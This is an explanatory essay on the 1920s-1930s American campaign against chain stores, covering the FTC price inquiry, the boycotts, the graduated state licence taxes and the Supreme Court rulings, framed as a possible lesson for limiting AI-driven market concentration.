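# What the anti-chain-store laws of the 1930s teach about slowing AI-driven concentration

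## What were chain stores, and why did they grow so fast before 1930?

A chain store is a retail firm that runs several shops under one owner and central management. Chains spread quickly through American towns in the 1920s, and between the late 1920s and 1941 rival shopkeepers and wholesalers won state taxes on them, a federal law against discriminatory pricing and state laws setting minimum retail prices. The campaign now interests people who want to tax or limit artificial intelligence (AI) because it also aimed to hold down concentration, the share of a market's sales that its largest firms hold. AI could raise concentration among its developers, if a few firms come to hold most of the market for advanced models, chips or computing power. It could also do so in ordinary industries, if companies that use AI well grow at the expense of smaller rivals. The chains look more like these AI-using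 companies than like developers, since they sold much the same flour and soap as the shop next door and grew by handling it more cheaply.

### From maker to shop

Before chain stores, the maker of a box of cereal or a tin of peas usually sold it to a wholesaler, who resold it to shops. Wholesalers found suppliers, broke large lots into small ones and held a wider and deeper stock than a shopkeeper could afford (Raff, *Distribution*, in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, 2006). Often a broker arranged the sale between maker and buyer for a commission, without owning the goods. The final seller was the independent, a retailer who owned one shop, or too few to count as a chain.

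In 1909 the Kellogg company charged wholesalers 6.8 cents for a box of corn flakes and set the price to retailers at 7.8 cents, according to Marc Levinson's *The FTC Seeks to Shelter Mom & Pop, Again*. Customers paid 10 cents, so nearly a third of their money went to the wholesaler and the shop. Kellogg gave no discount for large orders, which pleased small grocers, but shoppers looked for cheaper cereals, and the company soon began quietly cutting prices for its biggest buyers.

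The largest chain, the Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Company, or A&P, did the middlemen's work itself. Its New York office bought nationally advertised goods for all its shops. Ten buying offices, in cities such as Minneapolis, Seattle and New Orleans, bought directly from packers and producers. Some had begun as independent brokerages, whose owners A&P had put on salary. The offices collected a broker's commission, or a discount in its place, on practically everything they bought, and the money went to A&P. The Federal Trade Commission's *Chain Stores* (1935), the final report of a long inquiry, puts the ten offices' purchases in 1932 at about $255 million. A separate subsidiary, the Atlantic Commission Company, bought fruit and vegetables and sold about 30 percent of them to other distributors, including some of A&P's competitors.

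Most of the large chains also ran warehouses to supply their shops, and some ran factories. A&P, for example, canned fish and made macaroni. But most chains did little manufacturing, and those that answered the Commission's questions made only about 7 percent of their goods. Chains also still bought some goods from wholesalers. Among 555 chains that reported for both years, wholesalers' share of total purchases fell from 13 percent in 1922 to 8.5 percent in 1928. Small chains relied on wholesalers far more than big ones did.

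Harper (1981), in *The Anti-Chain Store Movement in the United States, 1927-1940*, traces the grocery chains' great expansion to the "economy store", which they adopted from about 1913. It gave no credit, made no deliveries, had plain fittings and carried a narrow range of goods that sold quickly enough for the owner to live on a thin margin. John Hartford, who ran A&P with his brother George, later said that the firm would rather sell 200 pounds of butter at one cent's profit than a smaller amount at a larger one, according to the local-history site PhillyHistory. Harper adds that customers were ready for such shops partly because wartime inflation had made them watch prices and national brands let them compare the same packet in two shops. Wider car ownership also made it easier to carry shopping home.

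### Growth to 1929

Chain stores existed long before the 1920s. A&P dates from 1859, and the first successful Woolworth shop, selling cheap household goods, opened in 1879. Harper reproduces the Commission's estimates of how many shops in 26 lines of trade belonged to chains of four or more: 3,300 in 1900, 9,900 in 1910, 36,000 in 1920 and 95,386 in 1929. The count roughly tripled every ten years, so chains grew at about the same rate in the 1920s as before, but from a much larger base. The Commission called the early figures "merely approximations", and Harper thinks they are somewhat low.

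Shops also became bigger. A&P had 3,799 shops in 1918 and 14,034 in 1925. It added few after that and never had many more than 16,000, but its sales rose from $440 million in 1925 to $1,054 million in 1929. Most chains grew by opening shops rather than buying competitors. Openings accounted for 89 percent of the shops that reporting chains had added through 1928. But Kroger, the leading grocer of the Midwest, bought 2,245 shops while opening 4,647, and Safeway, in the West, was formed through a series of mergers at the end of the decade.

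The chains' share of retailing in 1929 depends on the definition of a chain. The 1929 census, the first to cover retailing, generally counted a firm as a chain only if it had at least four shops. On its broadest total, 7,061 chains ran 159,638 shops, about 10 percent of all shops in the country, and made about 22 percent of sales. Without mail-order houses and a few other unusual types, chains had 9.4 percent of shops and 19.2 percent of sales. In its study of small towns, the Commission counted any two shops under common ownership as a chain. Data for earlier years are much scarcer. The Senate resolution that ordered the Commission's inquiry cited an estimate, which Harper considers a good one, that chains made 4 percent of retail sales in 1921 and 16 percent in 1927. Their share rose further in the early 1930s and then levelled off.

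Chains made a fifth of all retail sales, but thousands of separate firms shared that fifth, so it doesn't measure concentration. A&P's sales in 1929 were about 2 percent of all American retail sales. Among the chains that reported to the Commission, firms with 1,000 shops or more were under 1 percent of the total but had about half of the shops and 40 percent of the sales. The Commission saw no monopoly of retailing as a whole, and it thought competition from other chains and from independents kept any single grocery chain from having one. In drugs, the two large national chains together held 6.8 percent of sales. The Commission was more worried about future growth, which it expected to bring the chains closer to a monopolistic position.

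The national share mattered little to a shopkeeper in a small town. In 30 such towns that the Commission studied, the number of chain shops rose from 115 in 1926 to 218 in 1931, while the number of independents fell from 910 to 840. Nearly all the loss came in trades where the chains competed.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In May 1928 the Senate directed the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, to investigate chain stores. Among other things, the Senate asked how much of the chains' growth came from real savings in running shops and how much from low prices that only they could get from suppliers. The Commission sent questionnaires to well over a thousand chains, interviewed manufacturers and published 33 reports before its final one in December 1934.

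Its best evidence on prices comes from Washington, Memphis, Detroit and Cincinnati. Between August 1929 and early 1931 its agents collected prices from hundreds of independent grocers in each city (in Detroit they covered 2,964 shops of all kinds, about 40 percent of the total). They mostly compared brands that both chains and independents carried. They then found out what the chains and the independents' suppliers had paid for the same goods, after all special discounts. The simple averages, which count every item once, are as follows.

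| City | Grocery items | Independents' prices above chains' | Part of the gap due to cheaper buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC | 274 | 7.3% | 32.8% |
| Memphis | 193 | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Detroit | 183 | 7.2% | 34.4% |
| Cincinnati (larger chains) | 120 | 6.3% | 18.6% |

In Detroit, the 183 items cost a shopper $35.66 at the independents and $33.26 at the chains, a gap of $2.41 before rounding. The chains had paid $24.53 for the goods, while the independents' wholesalers, or the independents themselves where they bought direct, had paid $25.35. Cheaper buying explains 83 cents of the gap. The other $1.58 arose because the chains added less to their costs than the wholesalers and independents together added to theirs.

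When the Commission weighted each item by the quantity sold, the price gap in groceries was 6.4 to 10.5 percent, and the share of that gap due to cheaper buying fell to between 3 and 36 percent, depending on the city and the weights. In drugstores the gap was wider, about 10 to 12 percent on simple averages, and cheaper buying accounted for at most 14 percent of it.

These tables fit badly with the Commission's conclusion that lower buying prices were "a most substantial, if not the chief, factor" in the chains' lower selling prices. Lower buying prices accounted for less than half of the gap in selling prices in every city, and for a third or less in most. This matters for the laws that followed, because a law against cheap buying could reach only the smaller part of the chains' advantage.

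Chains did have a buying advantage, and it did not always reflect the size of their orders. In 1930, manufacturers reporting to the Commission gave special allowances, such as payments for advertising or display, worth 2.02 percent of their sales to grocery chains and 0.91 percent of those to wholesalers. Of 129 grocery manufacturers interviewed by the Commission's staff, 76 admitted giving chains better terms. Thirty-three said that chains had used threats or coercion, and 23 of those had given in. The chains mostly threatened to buy elsewhere, make the product themselves or discourage its sale in their stores, all of which they had a legal right to do.

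Most of the price gap came from how the chains operated, partly by offering less service and paying lower wages. Chains that sold only for cash ran 87.5 percent of the shops in the Commission's survey, and chains that made few or no deliveries ran about 81 percent. An independent's higher price often covered credit and delivery as well as the groceries, so the gap overstates how much more independents charged for the same thing. In January 1931, full-time sales staff in eight trades earned an average of $21.61 a week at chains and $28.48 at independents. Chains in small towns, however, paid much higher rents than independents, often for better sites, and could afford them because each shop sold more.

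Customers who cared most about price went to the chains. In the small towns, 35 percent of the poorer people who answered the Commission said they did more than half of their buying at chains, compared with 17 percent of the better off. Credit was the most common reason for staying with an independent store.

Independents could get part of the chains' buying advantage while keeping ownership of their shops. Many joined voluntary chains, in which separately owned shops buy and advertise together, sometimes led by a wholesaler. The Commission estimated that about 53,400 grocers belonged to such groups around the start of 1930, slightly more than the number of grocery shops that ordinary chains owned. In Washington, one group's buying costs were about a quarter of the way from those of other independents down to those of the cheapest-buying chain. In Memphis, another group's were halfway down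 to those of the two chains that Kroger owned there. These comparisons cover only 136 items in Washington and 95 in Memphis, but they suggest that buying at scale did not require a single owner.

### Grocers in Washington, DC

The Commission compared averages, which don't show how much independents differed from one another. In *Competition, productivity, and survival of grocery stores in the Great Depression*, Basker, Vickers and Ziebarth (2018) combined the 1929 census forms of almost 1,900 Washington grocery shops with the Commission's records of prices and stock. They used a 1935 business directory to see which shops had survived.

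Chain shops had lower prices and were more productive on average, though Safeway was particularly cheap. Chain shops all performed at about the same level, while independents ranged from very poor to excellent, and the best independents were at least as productive as the best chain shops. This suggests that much of the chains' lead came from having few bad shops, which fits the idea that they had found a routine and could copy it. Location may also have helped, since chains tended to be in neighbourhoods with fewer competitors per person, as the three economists explain in a summary for LSE Business Review.

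Between 1929 and 1935, more productive shops, larger shops and shops with lower prices survived at higher rates. Among the chains, "combination" shops, which sold fresh meat as well as dry groceries, did much better than the older kind. Among independents, a wide assortment strongly predicted survival. Small chains lost a larger proportion of their shops than single-shop independents did, and the large chains' records varied too much to support a general rule.

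These are correlations from one city during a depression, and they cannot separate the effects of good management from those of a good site or loyal customers. Washington was also unusual in that chains made about a quarter of its retail sales in 1929, the highest share in the country, compared with one fourteenth in Mississippi.

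## Who fought the chains, and what did they want?

The campaign against the chains began by urging shoppers to avoid them. When that failed, its leaders turned to taxes and price laws. Grocers, druggists and wholesalers made up most of the movement, chiefly in the South and Midwest, and politicians added a broader argument about who should own American businesses.

### The trade-at-home campaigns

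In March 1926, the chamber of commerce in Petersburg, Virginia, sponsored a meeting of 500 retailers, wholesalers and sympathisers, who raised money for publicity against chain stores. Harper counts this among the first significant "trade-at-home" campaigns, which urged people to buy only from locally owned shops. Soon afterwards the chamber in Jacksonville, Illinois, ran a series of newspaper advertisements by George Schulte, editor of the trade paper *Interstate Grocer*. Schulte praised the local merchant for paying taxes, supporting charities and giving credit to people who had fallen on hard times. After three months he admitted that the results had been "nothing startling".

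Wholesalers had at least as much to lose as shopkeepers, because the chains bypassed them. In Illinois and Michigan their associations paid for advertising praising "home-owned stores", and the retailers smartened up their shops in return. An insurance man led the campaign in Kalamazoo, Michigan, because his merchant clients were struggling to pay their premiums. Wholesalers of groceries, hardware and tobacco shared the costs with four banks, several bakeries and a sausage maker. The American Wholesale Grocers' Association printed a pamphlet warning housewives about short weight and rigged adding machines, and distributed two million copies in 18 months.

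These local efforts reached a national audience in October 1929. W. K. Henderson owned an iron works in Shreveport, Louisiana, and a radio station, KWKH, which on winter nights reached most of the country outside the Northeast and the west coast. Philip Lieber, the head of a Shreveport loan company, was having trouble collecting from local merchants and went on KWKH to blame the chains. Thousands of letters and telegrams followed, and Henderson took up the cause. "We can drive them out in thirty days", he told listeners, if they stopped shopping at the chains. He read out accusations that chain clerks short-changed customers and sold memberships in a new group, the Merchant Minute Men, for $12. According to a federal examiner, he had collected $373,500 from 35,000 members by the end of 1930. By comparison, the National Association of Retail Grocers had a budget of about $100,000 a year.

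Henderson's charge of short weight had some basis. When the Federal Trade Commission bought loose goods such as beans and sugar in four cities, the chains' parcels were about a third of one percent too light on average, while the independents' were very slightly too heavy. At a later antitrust trial, A&P's records showed that in 1927 its shops had made net "stock gains" of $5.6 million, the amount they took in beyond the billed value of their goods. Their operating profit that year was only $1.6 million. Some of these gains had innocent causes, such as selling an item above its billed price, and the judge declined to conclude that the gains were intentional. Harper thinks public hostility helped restrain the practice somewhat after 1930.

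The campaign against chain stores spread quickly but unevenly. In early 1930 *Business Week* counted 260 anti-chain organisations in 35 states. The Midwest had 119 of them and the South 110, while New England had four and the Pacific coast three.

The evidence that boycotts hurt the chains is weak. In the first half of 1930, sales fell by 5.7 percent at Kroger and 4.2 percent at the National Tea Company, two grocery chains strong in the Midwest, while they rose by 19.3 percent at First National Stores in New England, where there was little agitation against chains. But other factors may explain the difference. Kroger and National Tea both had management problems, and the Depression reached the interior before the coasts. Over the same months, department store sales fell by 18 percent in Detroit and rose by 15 percent in New York. In Louisiana itself, the two biggest grocery chains added stores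 in early 1930. An official of the chains' trade association conceded that the radio attacks had occasionally reduced sales in some localities, though he blamed the Depression for most of the decline.

Local campaigns rarely lasted more than 90 days. Henderson's standing fell when a Wisconsin newspaper revealed that he had kept unions out of his iron works, and again when he tried to sell trading stamps, which most retailers hated. The federal examiner found that Henderson had used $151,800 of the Minute Men's money to pay the iron works' creditors. He sold the station in 1933.

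### From boycott to legislation

The merchants never agreed among themselves. C. H. Janssen, secretary of the National Association of Retail Grocers, condemned the many people who had joined the fight purely for money, including the Minute Men. Ordinary members rebelled at the association's 1930 convention and passed a motion for a "more aggressive policy", but it changed little. The dry-goods retailers' association, which big department stores dominated, called the agitation unethical. The druggists put their main effort into fair trade laws, which let a manufacturer set a minimum retail price. In later years independent grocers in the East often cooperated with the chains, while those in the South and West stayed militant.

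Other local businesses mostly stayed out of the fight. Only five of the 260 organisations that *Business Week* counted were chambers of commerce. Landlords liked the rents that chains paid, and newspapers depended on the chains' advertising. Farmers had little sympathy for shopkeepers. Of 952 readers who wrote to the *Farm Journal*, 716 favoured the chains and 197 opposed them. This sample was self-selected, and two-thirds of the writers were women, who did most of the shopping.

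Trade unions were divided. Louisiana's state federation of labour urged workers to discourage chain stores by every lawful means. The unions that organised shop workers refused to take sides, partly because their leaders hoped that a few large employers would be easier to organise than thousands of small ones. In San Francisco and Oakland, interviewers noticed that when union men opposed the chains, their wives often shopped at them anyway.

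A boycott required campaigners to win customers over every day, while a tax, as Harper points out, needed only one victory in the legislature and another in the courts. Missouri's legislature considered the first chain store tax in 1923, according to Scroop's *The Anti-Chain Store Movement and the Politics of Consumption* (2008). In 1927 Maryland, North Carolina, Georgia and Pennsylvania became the first states to pass one. North Carolina and Georgia also had the most anti-chain organisations in the South in 1930, so the two kinds of protest grew in some of the same places. Legislators acted on a larger scale after the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana tax in 1931. They introduced 225 anti-chain bills in 42 states in 1933 alone, and 26 states passed laws between 1931 and 1937.

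By then popular agitation was fading and politicians had taken the lead. Huey Long, the governor of Louisiana and later a senator, had gone on Henderson's radio station to compare the chains to yellow fever. Gerald Nye, a Republican senator from North Dakota, asked the Senate in January 1931 to let the Federal Trade Commission hear complaints about the chains' trade practices. The most persistent was Wright Patman, a congressman from one of the country's poorest districts, around Texarkana, Texas. Patman thought that northern banks and corporations treated the South and West as colonies, and he wanted to protect the independence of local producers. He gave his name to the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which restricted price discrimination, or selling the same goods to competing buyers at different prices. In 1938 he proposed a national chain store tax, which Congress never passed.

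The merchants wanted government to curb the chains but not to regulate their own trade. In much of Europe during the 1930s, new shopkeepers as well as chains needed permission to open. American independents seldom asked for such controls and generally believed that anyone had the right to go into business. Harper notes that their demand for curbs on the chains departed from the principles they followed in their own part of the trade. They justified the exception by arguing that chains drained money from towns and owed their low prices to unfair buying power, and that a country of shop owners was freer than a country of clerks.

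### Did chains drain money from towns?

Schulte argued in Jacksonville advertisements that money spent in a home-owned store would "revolve" from farmer to doctor to carpenter, each of whom kept a little profit, while money spent at a chain went to New York. Harper calls this undiluted mercantilism, the old doctrine that a place grows rich by keeping its money at home, and observes that American prosperity had grown along with trade between cities.

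The Commission's basket of groceries in Detroit gives a rough check on how much money a chain could take out of a town. The goods cost about $25 before markup, whether a chain or an independent sold them. In a small town, most of that money would have left either way, because the makers of packaged food were elsewhere. The chain added $8.73. It paid local wages and rent out of that, so the town could lose only the rest, such as profits and head-office salaries. Independents and their wholesalers together added $10.31, and some of that also left if the wholesaler was in another city. The chain's customer saved $2.41 and could spend it in town.

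Some local people did lose business. Chains insured their shops through national contracts, so local agents lost premiums, and small-town hotels had fewer travelling salesmen as guests. Bankers complained that chains kept tiny deposits and sent their takings to headquarters, although most of the small-town bankers who gave the Commission a clear opinion were satisfied with chain accounts. Chains had also neglected local charities, but in 1928 their new trade association adopted a code of ethics that promised support for local causes, and by 1930 all but one of its members supported chambers of commerce. The argument was therefore right about some payments, but it didn't describe how towns generally earned their living.

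### Did chains win by unfair buying power?

Merchants had better evidence for this complaint, since chains did get special terms from manufacturers, sometimes by threatening them. But paying less for goods explained less than half of the chains' price advantage.

Henderson also claimed that manufacturers secretly packed smaller packets for the chains. He kept samples in his studio and showed visitors that Quaker Oats sold a cereal in six-ounce and seven-ounce packets. The company denied that it packed different sizes for different shops. Better Business Bureaus (local groups that police advertising) investigated in Indianapolis and Columbus, Ohio, and found no truth in the charge, but they did so months later, after a few manufacturers had started offering independents the smaller packets too.

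Independents were also catching up with the chains by forming voluntary chains. The chain companies argued in court in 1933 that these groups had substantially all the benefits of chain methods. Even Justice Brandeis, their strongest opponent on the bench, accepted that independents were overcoming the chains' advantages through cooperation. A tax on the number of shops was in any case a poor remedy for unfair buying, since it fell equally on all chains, whether or not they extracted secret discounts.

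### Owners and clerks

North Dakotans often made the third argument in their letters to Senator Nye in 1930 and 1931. Stephen Barnes, who owned a variety store in Williston, feared that merchants who had spent a lifetime building a business would end up as underpaid clerks with no hope of a partnership or a shop of their own, which he called "nothing but serfdom". A department store owner in New Rockford wrote that it had become very hard for a young man to start a business. Low prices could not resolve this complaint, because it was about the kind of work people would do.

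Louis Brandeis made the fullest case against the chains. He had shaped President Woodrow Wilson's policy on monopoly before joining the Supreme Court. In *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), thirteen companies, twelve of them chain owners, challenged a Florida licence fee that rose with the number of shops under one owner. The Court struck down the higher fee for chains with shops in more than one county. Brandeis would have upheld the whole law. He began by saying that the law's main purpose was to protect independent shops from the chains and that revenue came second.

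Brandeis argued that because a state grants the right to do business as a corporation, it may refuse that right or charge for it. This applied to all the plaintiffs, which were corporations. He added that for most of American history, states had used this power to keep companies small. New York limited a business corporation's capital to $2 million until 1881 and $5 million until 1890. The limits fell when states, led by New Jersey, began to compete for company registrations in what Brandeis called a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

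Drawing on Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's new book, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), he wrote that 200 corporations controlled about a quarter of the nation's wealth and that a few hundred people dominated them. He blamed the resulting inequality for much of the Depression and called the system a "Frankenstein monster" that the states had created through their own laws. Five of the plaintiffs were among the 200, and together they ran 19,718 shops. He wrote that Florida's citizens might have believed the chain store was "converting independent tradesmen into clerks" and sapping the hope of smaller towns.

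Finally, Brandeis argued that a state could impose such a tax without showing any economic need for it, because Americans had the right to keep the institutions they wanted and end those they did not. He thought it debatable whether efficiency increased with size, but his argument would hold even if the chains were cheaper and had done nothing unfair, so it is much harder to refute with price data than the other two arguments.

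Brandeis defended Florida's right to tax chains and wrote that the wisdom of the choice was no concern of the Court. He did not try to show that chains had turned many owners into clerks, so his argument is not evidence that they had. In the 30 small towns the Commission studied, the number of independents fell by about 8 percent in five years, a real but slow loss. Brandeis's legal theory also fitted the statute loosely, since Florida taxed individuals who owned several shops as well as corporations. No other justice adopted it. Scroop found a letter in which Harlan Stone, usually an ally, told Brandeis that he was "too much an advocate of this kind of legislation".

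The legal scholar Richard Schragger defended Brandeis's position in a 2005 *Iowa Law Review* article, which presents the localism of the anti-chain movement as a progressive alternative to the centralised liberal state that emerged during the Second World War. The political philosopher Michael Sandel had earlier called the local grocers and druggists "the last bearers of republican virtue". On this view, the number of independent owners matters to democracy, and preserving them justifies slightly higher grocery bills.

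Critics reply that many village merchants were local monopolists. They were often the only reliable source of credit where cash was scarce, and in the South they supplied farmers on credit against the coming crop. Some became large landowners by foreclosing when the crop failed. The Farmers' Alliance, a major farm movement of the late nineteenth century, refused to admit storekeepers as members. Harper also mentions "gentlemen's agreements" in which a town's merchants promised not to bid against one another for sites above a certain rent, until the chains arrived and broke the agreements. Scroop finds the monopoly charge plausible but stresses that the merchants did not see themselves as monopolists.

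The claim that a town of independents was a town of free people fits the shop owners better than their customers. A customer in debt to the only shop was much less free than its owner, and a chain that sold for cash gave that customer a second choice. Farm readers also praised the chains for serving everyone without favouritism. Local control harmed other people too. Patman opposed federal laws against lynching and voted against the civil rights bills of the 1950s and 1960s, and Scroop concedes that the localism central to this politics sometimes entrenched harmful local hierarchies.

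But people with no shop to protect also resented distant control, so the argument about clerks was more than an excuse for the owners' self-interest. In Annapolis, Maryland, in 1935, a visiting superintendent dismissed the manager and clerk of a chain grocery in front of a Saturday-night crowd, saying that Annapolis men did not produce. Some of the store's shoppers beat him, others slashed his tyres, and the police had to escort him to the railway station.

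### The historians' dispute

Most historians who wrote about the movement before the 1990s treated it as a lost cause. In 1963 Richard Hofstadter called opposition to monopoly "one of the faded passions of American reform". Ellis Hawley, the leading historian of the New Deal's policy on monopoly, described the anti-chain campaign as a crusade of popular demagogues and colourful rogues, and thought most Americans would eventually choose efficiency over smallness. In a 1982 article Harper wrote that the agitation belonged to a past that most independent retailers could no longer understand.

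Scroop thinks this judgement leaves out too much. He sees the movement as serious opposition to monopoly that grew out of nineteenth-century farm protests and continued in twentieth-century consumer politics. His best evidence for the later link is Patman, who in the late 1960s and early 1970s campaigned against bank holding companies alongside Ralph Nader, the country's leading consumer advocate. The sociologists Paul Ingram and Hayagreeva Rao also reject the idea of total failure, but for a different reason. They argue in *Store Wars* (2004) that the fight changed the chains, since A&P emerged from it with unions and more protection for its farm suppliers.

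Harper's comparison with Britain partly supports Scroop's side. British chains and consumer cooperatives together had about as large a share of retailing as large distributors had in the United States, yet British shopkeepers hardly asked for laws against them. Economic injury alone therefore cannot explain the American movement. Harper points to public sympathy for the "little fellow" in business, which he thinks was distinctively American, and to resentment of Wall Street in the South and West. He also gives more ordinary reasons, such as the slower growth of British chains and the wider use of fixed retail prices in Britain.

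The two sides are partly answering different questions. Hofstadter, Hawley and Harper ask whether the movement could have won, and its short boycotts, divided trade associations and indifferent farmers support their doubts. Scroop asks whether the movement's ideas deserved to be taken seriously and whether they lasted. His evidence comes mainly from politicians, judges and letter-writers, so it shows that the ideas survived among reformers but is weaker evidence of how many shoppers ever shared them.

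## How did the chain store taxes work, and what did the courts allow?

State legislators tried to hold back the chains by limiting how many shops one owner could run or by charging a yearly licence fee per shop that increased with the number of shops in the chain. They also tried taxing sales at a rate that rose with the owner's total sales. The courts threw out the limits in the 1920s and the rising sales taxes in the 1930s, but they let states set the licence fee as high as they liked. Most chain store taxes were therefore based on the number of shops, so a chain could lower its bill by running fewer, larger ones.

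### Limits on the number of shops

In 1927 legislators in several states, including Kansas, Iowa, Wisconsin and Arkansas, proposed banning anyone from owning more than five shops in the state. Only Maryland passed such a ban, and it applied only to Allegany County, where a wholesale grocer sponsored it. The law also set a $500 fee for each shop above five, so it appeared to tax the shops it prohibited, as Harper explains. A Pittsburgh grocery chain with nine shops in the county sued, and in April 1928 a county judge struck the law down. He found nothing in how chains did business that justified treating them as a separate legal class, and he praised their low prices and clean shops.

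Pennsylvania's law of the same year required every owner of a new drugstore, including every shareholder of a company that owned one, to be a licensed pharmacist. The Supreme Court struck it down in November 1928, reasoning that who held the shares had no real effect on public health because a licensed pharmacist already had to run each shop.

North Carolina and Georgia chose taxes, but they used the same five-shop threshold as the ban. North Carolina charged $50 a shop to owners of more than five, and Georgia charged $250 for each shop above the fifth. Courts struck down both taxes because they saw no "real and substantial difference" between owning five shops and owning six. North Carolina then passed a $50 fee on every shop after the first. The same state court upheld it, in an opinion by the same judge, because it did see a difference between one shop and a chain. Most later laws also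 charged nothing, or a few dollars, for an owner's first shop.

Florida also considered a flat limit. Its lower house voted in both 1935 and 1937 for a bill that would have allowed each owner only one shop. J. H. McLaurin, himself a leader of the anti-chain movement, compared it to a law against owning two suits of clothes. The state senate stopped the bill both times, by 18 votes to 16 in 1937.

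### Fees that rose with the size of the chain

The licence fees were charged per shop, at rates that rose in bands as a chain added shops. Each rate applied only to the shops in its own band. In 1929 Indiana passed the law that became the model for most later ones, and it raised its upper rates in 1933, after the Supreme Court had approved the tax.

| Shops under one owner in Indiana | Yearly fee per shop, 1929 law | Yearly fee per shop, 1933 law |
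|---|---|---|
| First | $3 | $3 |
| Second to fifth | $10 | $10 |
| Sixth to tenth | $15 | $20 |
| Eleventh to twentieth | $20 | $30 |
| Each above twenty | $25 | $150 |

Lafayette Jackson owned 225 small grocery shops in Indianapolis, with total sales of a little over $1 million. The 1929 schedule cost him $5,443 a year, or about half a percent of his sales. At the 1933 rates the same shops would have owed $31,193, about 3 percent.

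At the end of 1933 the Federal Trade Commission found licence taxes of this kind in force in 13 states, no two of them alike. A chain of 25 shops owed $396 a year in Maine and $12,500 in Idaho. Idaho's bill was so large partly because, once a chain reached 20 shops, the top fee of $500 applied to every shop it owned in the state, including the first.

These laws counted only the shops inside the taxing state, so a national chain with a few shops there paid less than a local chain with many. Louisiana's 1934 law, which Huey Long reputedly drafted himself, still taxed only shops in Louisiana but set the fee by the number of shops the chain had anywhere. A chain with 76 to 100 shops in all paid $30 for each Louisiana shop, and a chain with more than 500 paid $550.

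The change mainly affected two rival grocers. H. G. Hill, a Louisiana company that had lobbied hard for the law, had 87 shops in the state, and A&P had 106. At those sizes, Hill would have owed about $10,200 under the state's 1932 schedule and A&P about $14,000. The new law charged Hill $2,610 and A&P $58,300. It helped one chain against another and did nothing directly for independents, though Long's admirers could call it a defence of local business against Wall Street.

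### What the fee cost a shop

Harper's census table for 1935 shows 127,482 chain stores with sales of $7.55 billion, an average of about $59,000 each. Indiana's original top fee of $25 was 0.04 percent of that average, and Louisiana's $550 was 0.9 percent.

Retailers' net margins, the share of sales left as profit, were also small. A&P's was 2.3 percent in 1932 and 1.75 percent in Iowa a few years later. At the Iowa margin, a shop selling $59,000 of goods earned about $1,040 a year, so a $25 fee took 2 percent of its profit and a $550 fee took more than half. Kroger's profit averaged only $347 a shop in 1932, so a $550 fee would have turned it into a loss.

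A chain that moved the trade of two such shops into one larger shop would have halved the fee. The larger shop would sell $118,000 of goods and still owe $550, or 0.47 percent of its sales. Where rates rose with the number of shops, having fewer of them could lower the rate as well. Merging shops would not have reduced a sales tax, since the merged shop sold just as much. The design of the chain store taxes created this incentive from the start, whether or not chains merged shops because of it.

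The fee therefore fell most heavily on firms with many small outlets. A federal court calculated what West Virginia's 1933 schedule, with a top fee of $250, would have cost several companies based on their 1932 trade in the state.

| Company | Outlets in West Virginia | Yearly tax | Tax as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sears, Roebuck | 4 | $19 | 0.003% |
| A&P | 198 | $38,521 | 0.3% |
| Standard Oil of New Jersey | 1,046 | $251,573 | 3.9% |

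Even a fee of 0.9 percent could not close the price gap of 6 to 7 percent that the Federal Trade Commission had found in groceries. The Commission concluded in its final report that a tax smaller than the chains' whole advantage would only slow their growth, while one as large as the advantage would end their low prices, and the public would pay for it. It expected a high pass-through, meaning that the chains would pass much of the tax on to customers as higher prices.

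### Why the Supreme Court accepted the fee

Chains argued that a state violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection when it taxed two similar groceries differently because of who owned them. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four in *State Board of Tax Commissioners v. Jackson* (1931), Lafayette Jackson's challenge to the Indiana tax.

Justice Owen Roberts wrote that the Court had only to ask whether chains and independents differed substantially, and that such differences "need not be great". The Court had once let Montana tax hand laundries and exempt steam laundries. Roberts thought chains differed from independents at least as much, because they bought in quantity, had ample capital, ran their own warehouses and shared advertising and management. He thought separate owners who cooperated in a voluntary chain could not integrate their shops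 as well as a single owner could. Harper points out that the chains had supplied much of his argument themselves, through their trade association, their magazines and their frequent talk of the new "science" of mass distribution.

Justice George Sutherland dissented, arguing that these advantages came from good management and large volume, not from the number of stores a firm owned, and that department stores and voluntary chains could have them too. He also warned that a Court which approved a $25 fee would find it hard to refuse a ruinous one. The economist C. F. Phillips sided with Sutherland in 1938, arguing that the chains' advantages did not rise steadily with their size. Harper answers that Phillips missed the legal point, because the Court required only a plausible difference between chain and independent stores.

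Both have a case. The voluntary chains that got part of the chains' buying advantage are evidence for Sutherland and Phillips's view of the economics, but a legislature did not need good economics to pass the Court's test. Timing also mattered, because two conservative justices had left the Court in 1930, and Harper thinks the Court of 1929 would probably have struck the tax down.

In *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), a Florida case, the U.S. Supreme Court again approved fees that rose with the number of shops an owner had. In his long dissent, Brandeis calculated that an owner of 100 Florida shops in more than one county paid an average of $33.65 per shop, while 100 independents in a voluntary chain paid $5 each.

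The majority rejected Florida's higher rate for chains in more than one county. Roberts gave the example of an owner with 14 shops who opened another. In the same county, the new shop added $10 to the owner's tax. A few feet over the county line, it added $85, made up of $15 for the new shop and $5 more for each of the other 14. Roberts could see no reason for the difference, because the county line had nothing to do with the size of the town or the value of the site. He also refused to assume that Florida meant to suppress big corporations, since the legislature had not said so.

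The Court did not decide whether a fee could be so high that it wiped out a company's profit until January 1935, in *Fox v. Standard Oil*. West Virginia had designed its tax with shops in mind, but the tax also covered filling stations. Standard Oil of New Jersey paid $240,173.50 for 1933, 42 percent of the tax's revenue. Its company-owned stations were fairly profitable, but the stations that agents ran for it had made an average profit of only $89.75 each in 1932. A lower court had found the tax confiscatory and struck it down as applied to the company.

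The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, again by five to four. Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that once a state had the power to levy a tax, its size was "a matter for the discretion of the lawmakers". Every chain with the same number of outlets paid the same amount, so in his view the law treated them equally, even if the tax hurt some lines of business more than others. He added that a state could deliberately make the tax heavy enough to discourage chains from adding shops. He wrote that some people might value "the quality of men" as much as "the quantity of trade".

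The four dissenters wrote no opinion. Nine months earlier they had joined the rest of the Court in upholding a Washington State tax that drove a margarine maker out of business there. Harper suspects they could accept the loss of a margarine firm but thought retailing too important to the economy to treat the same way.

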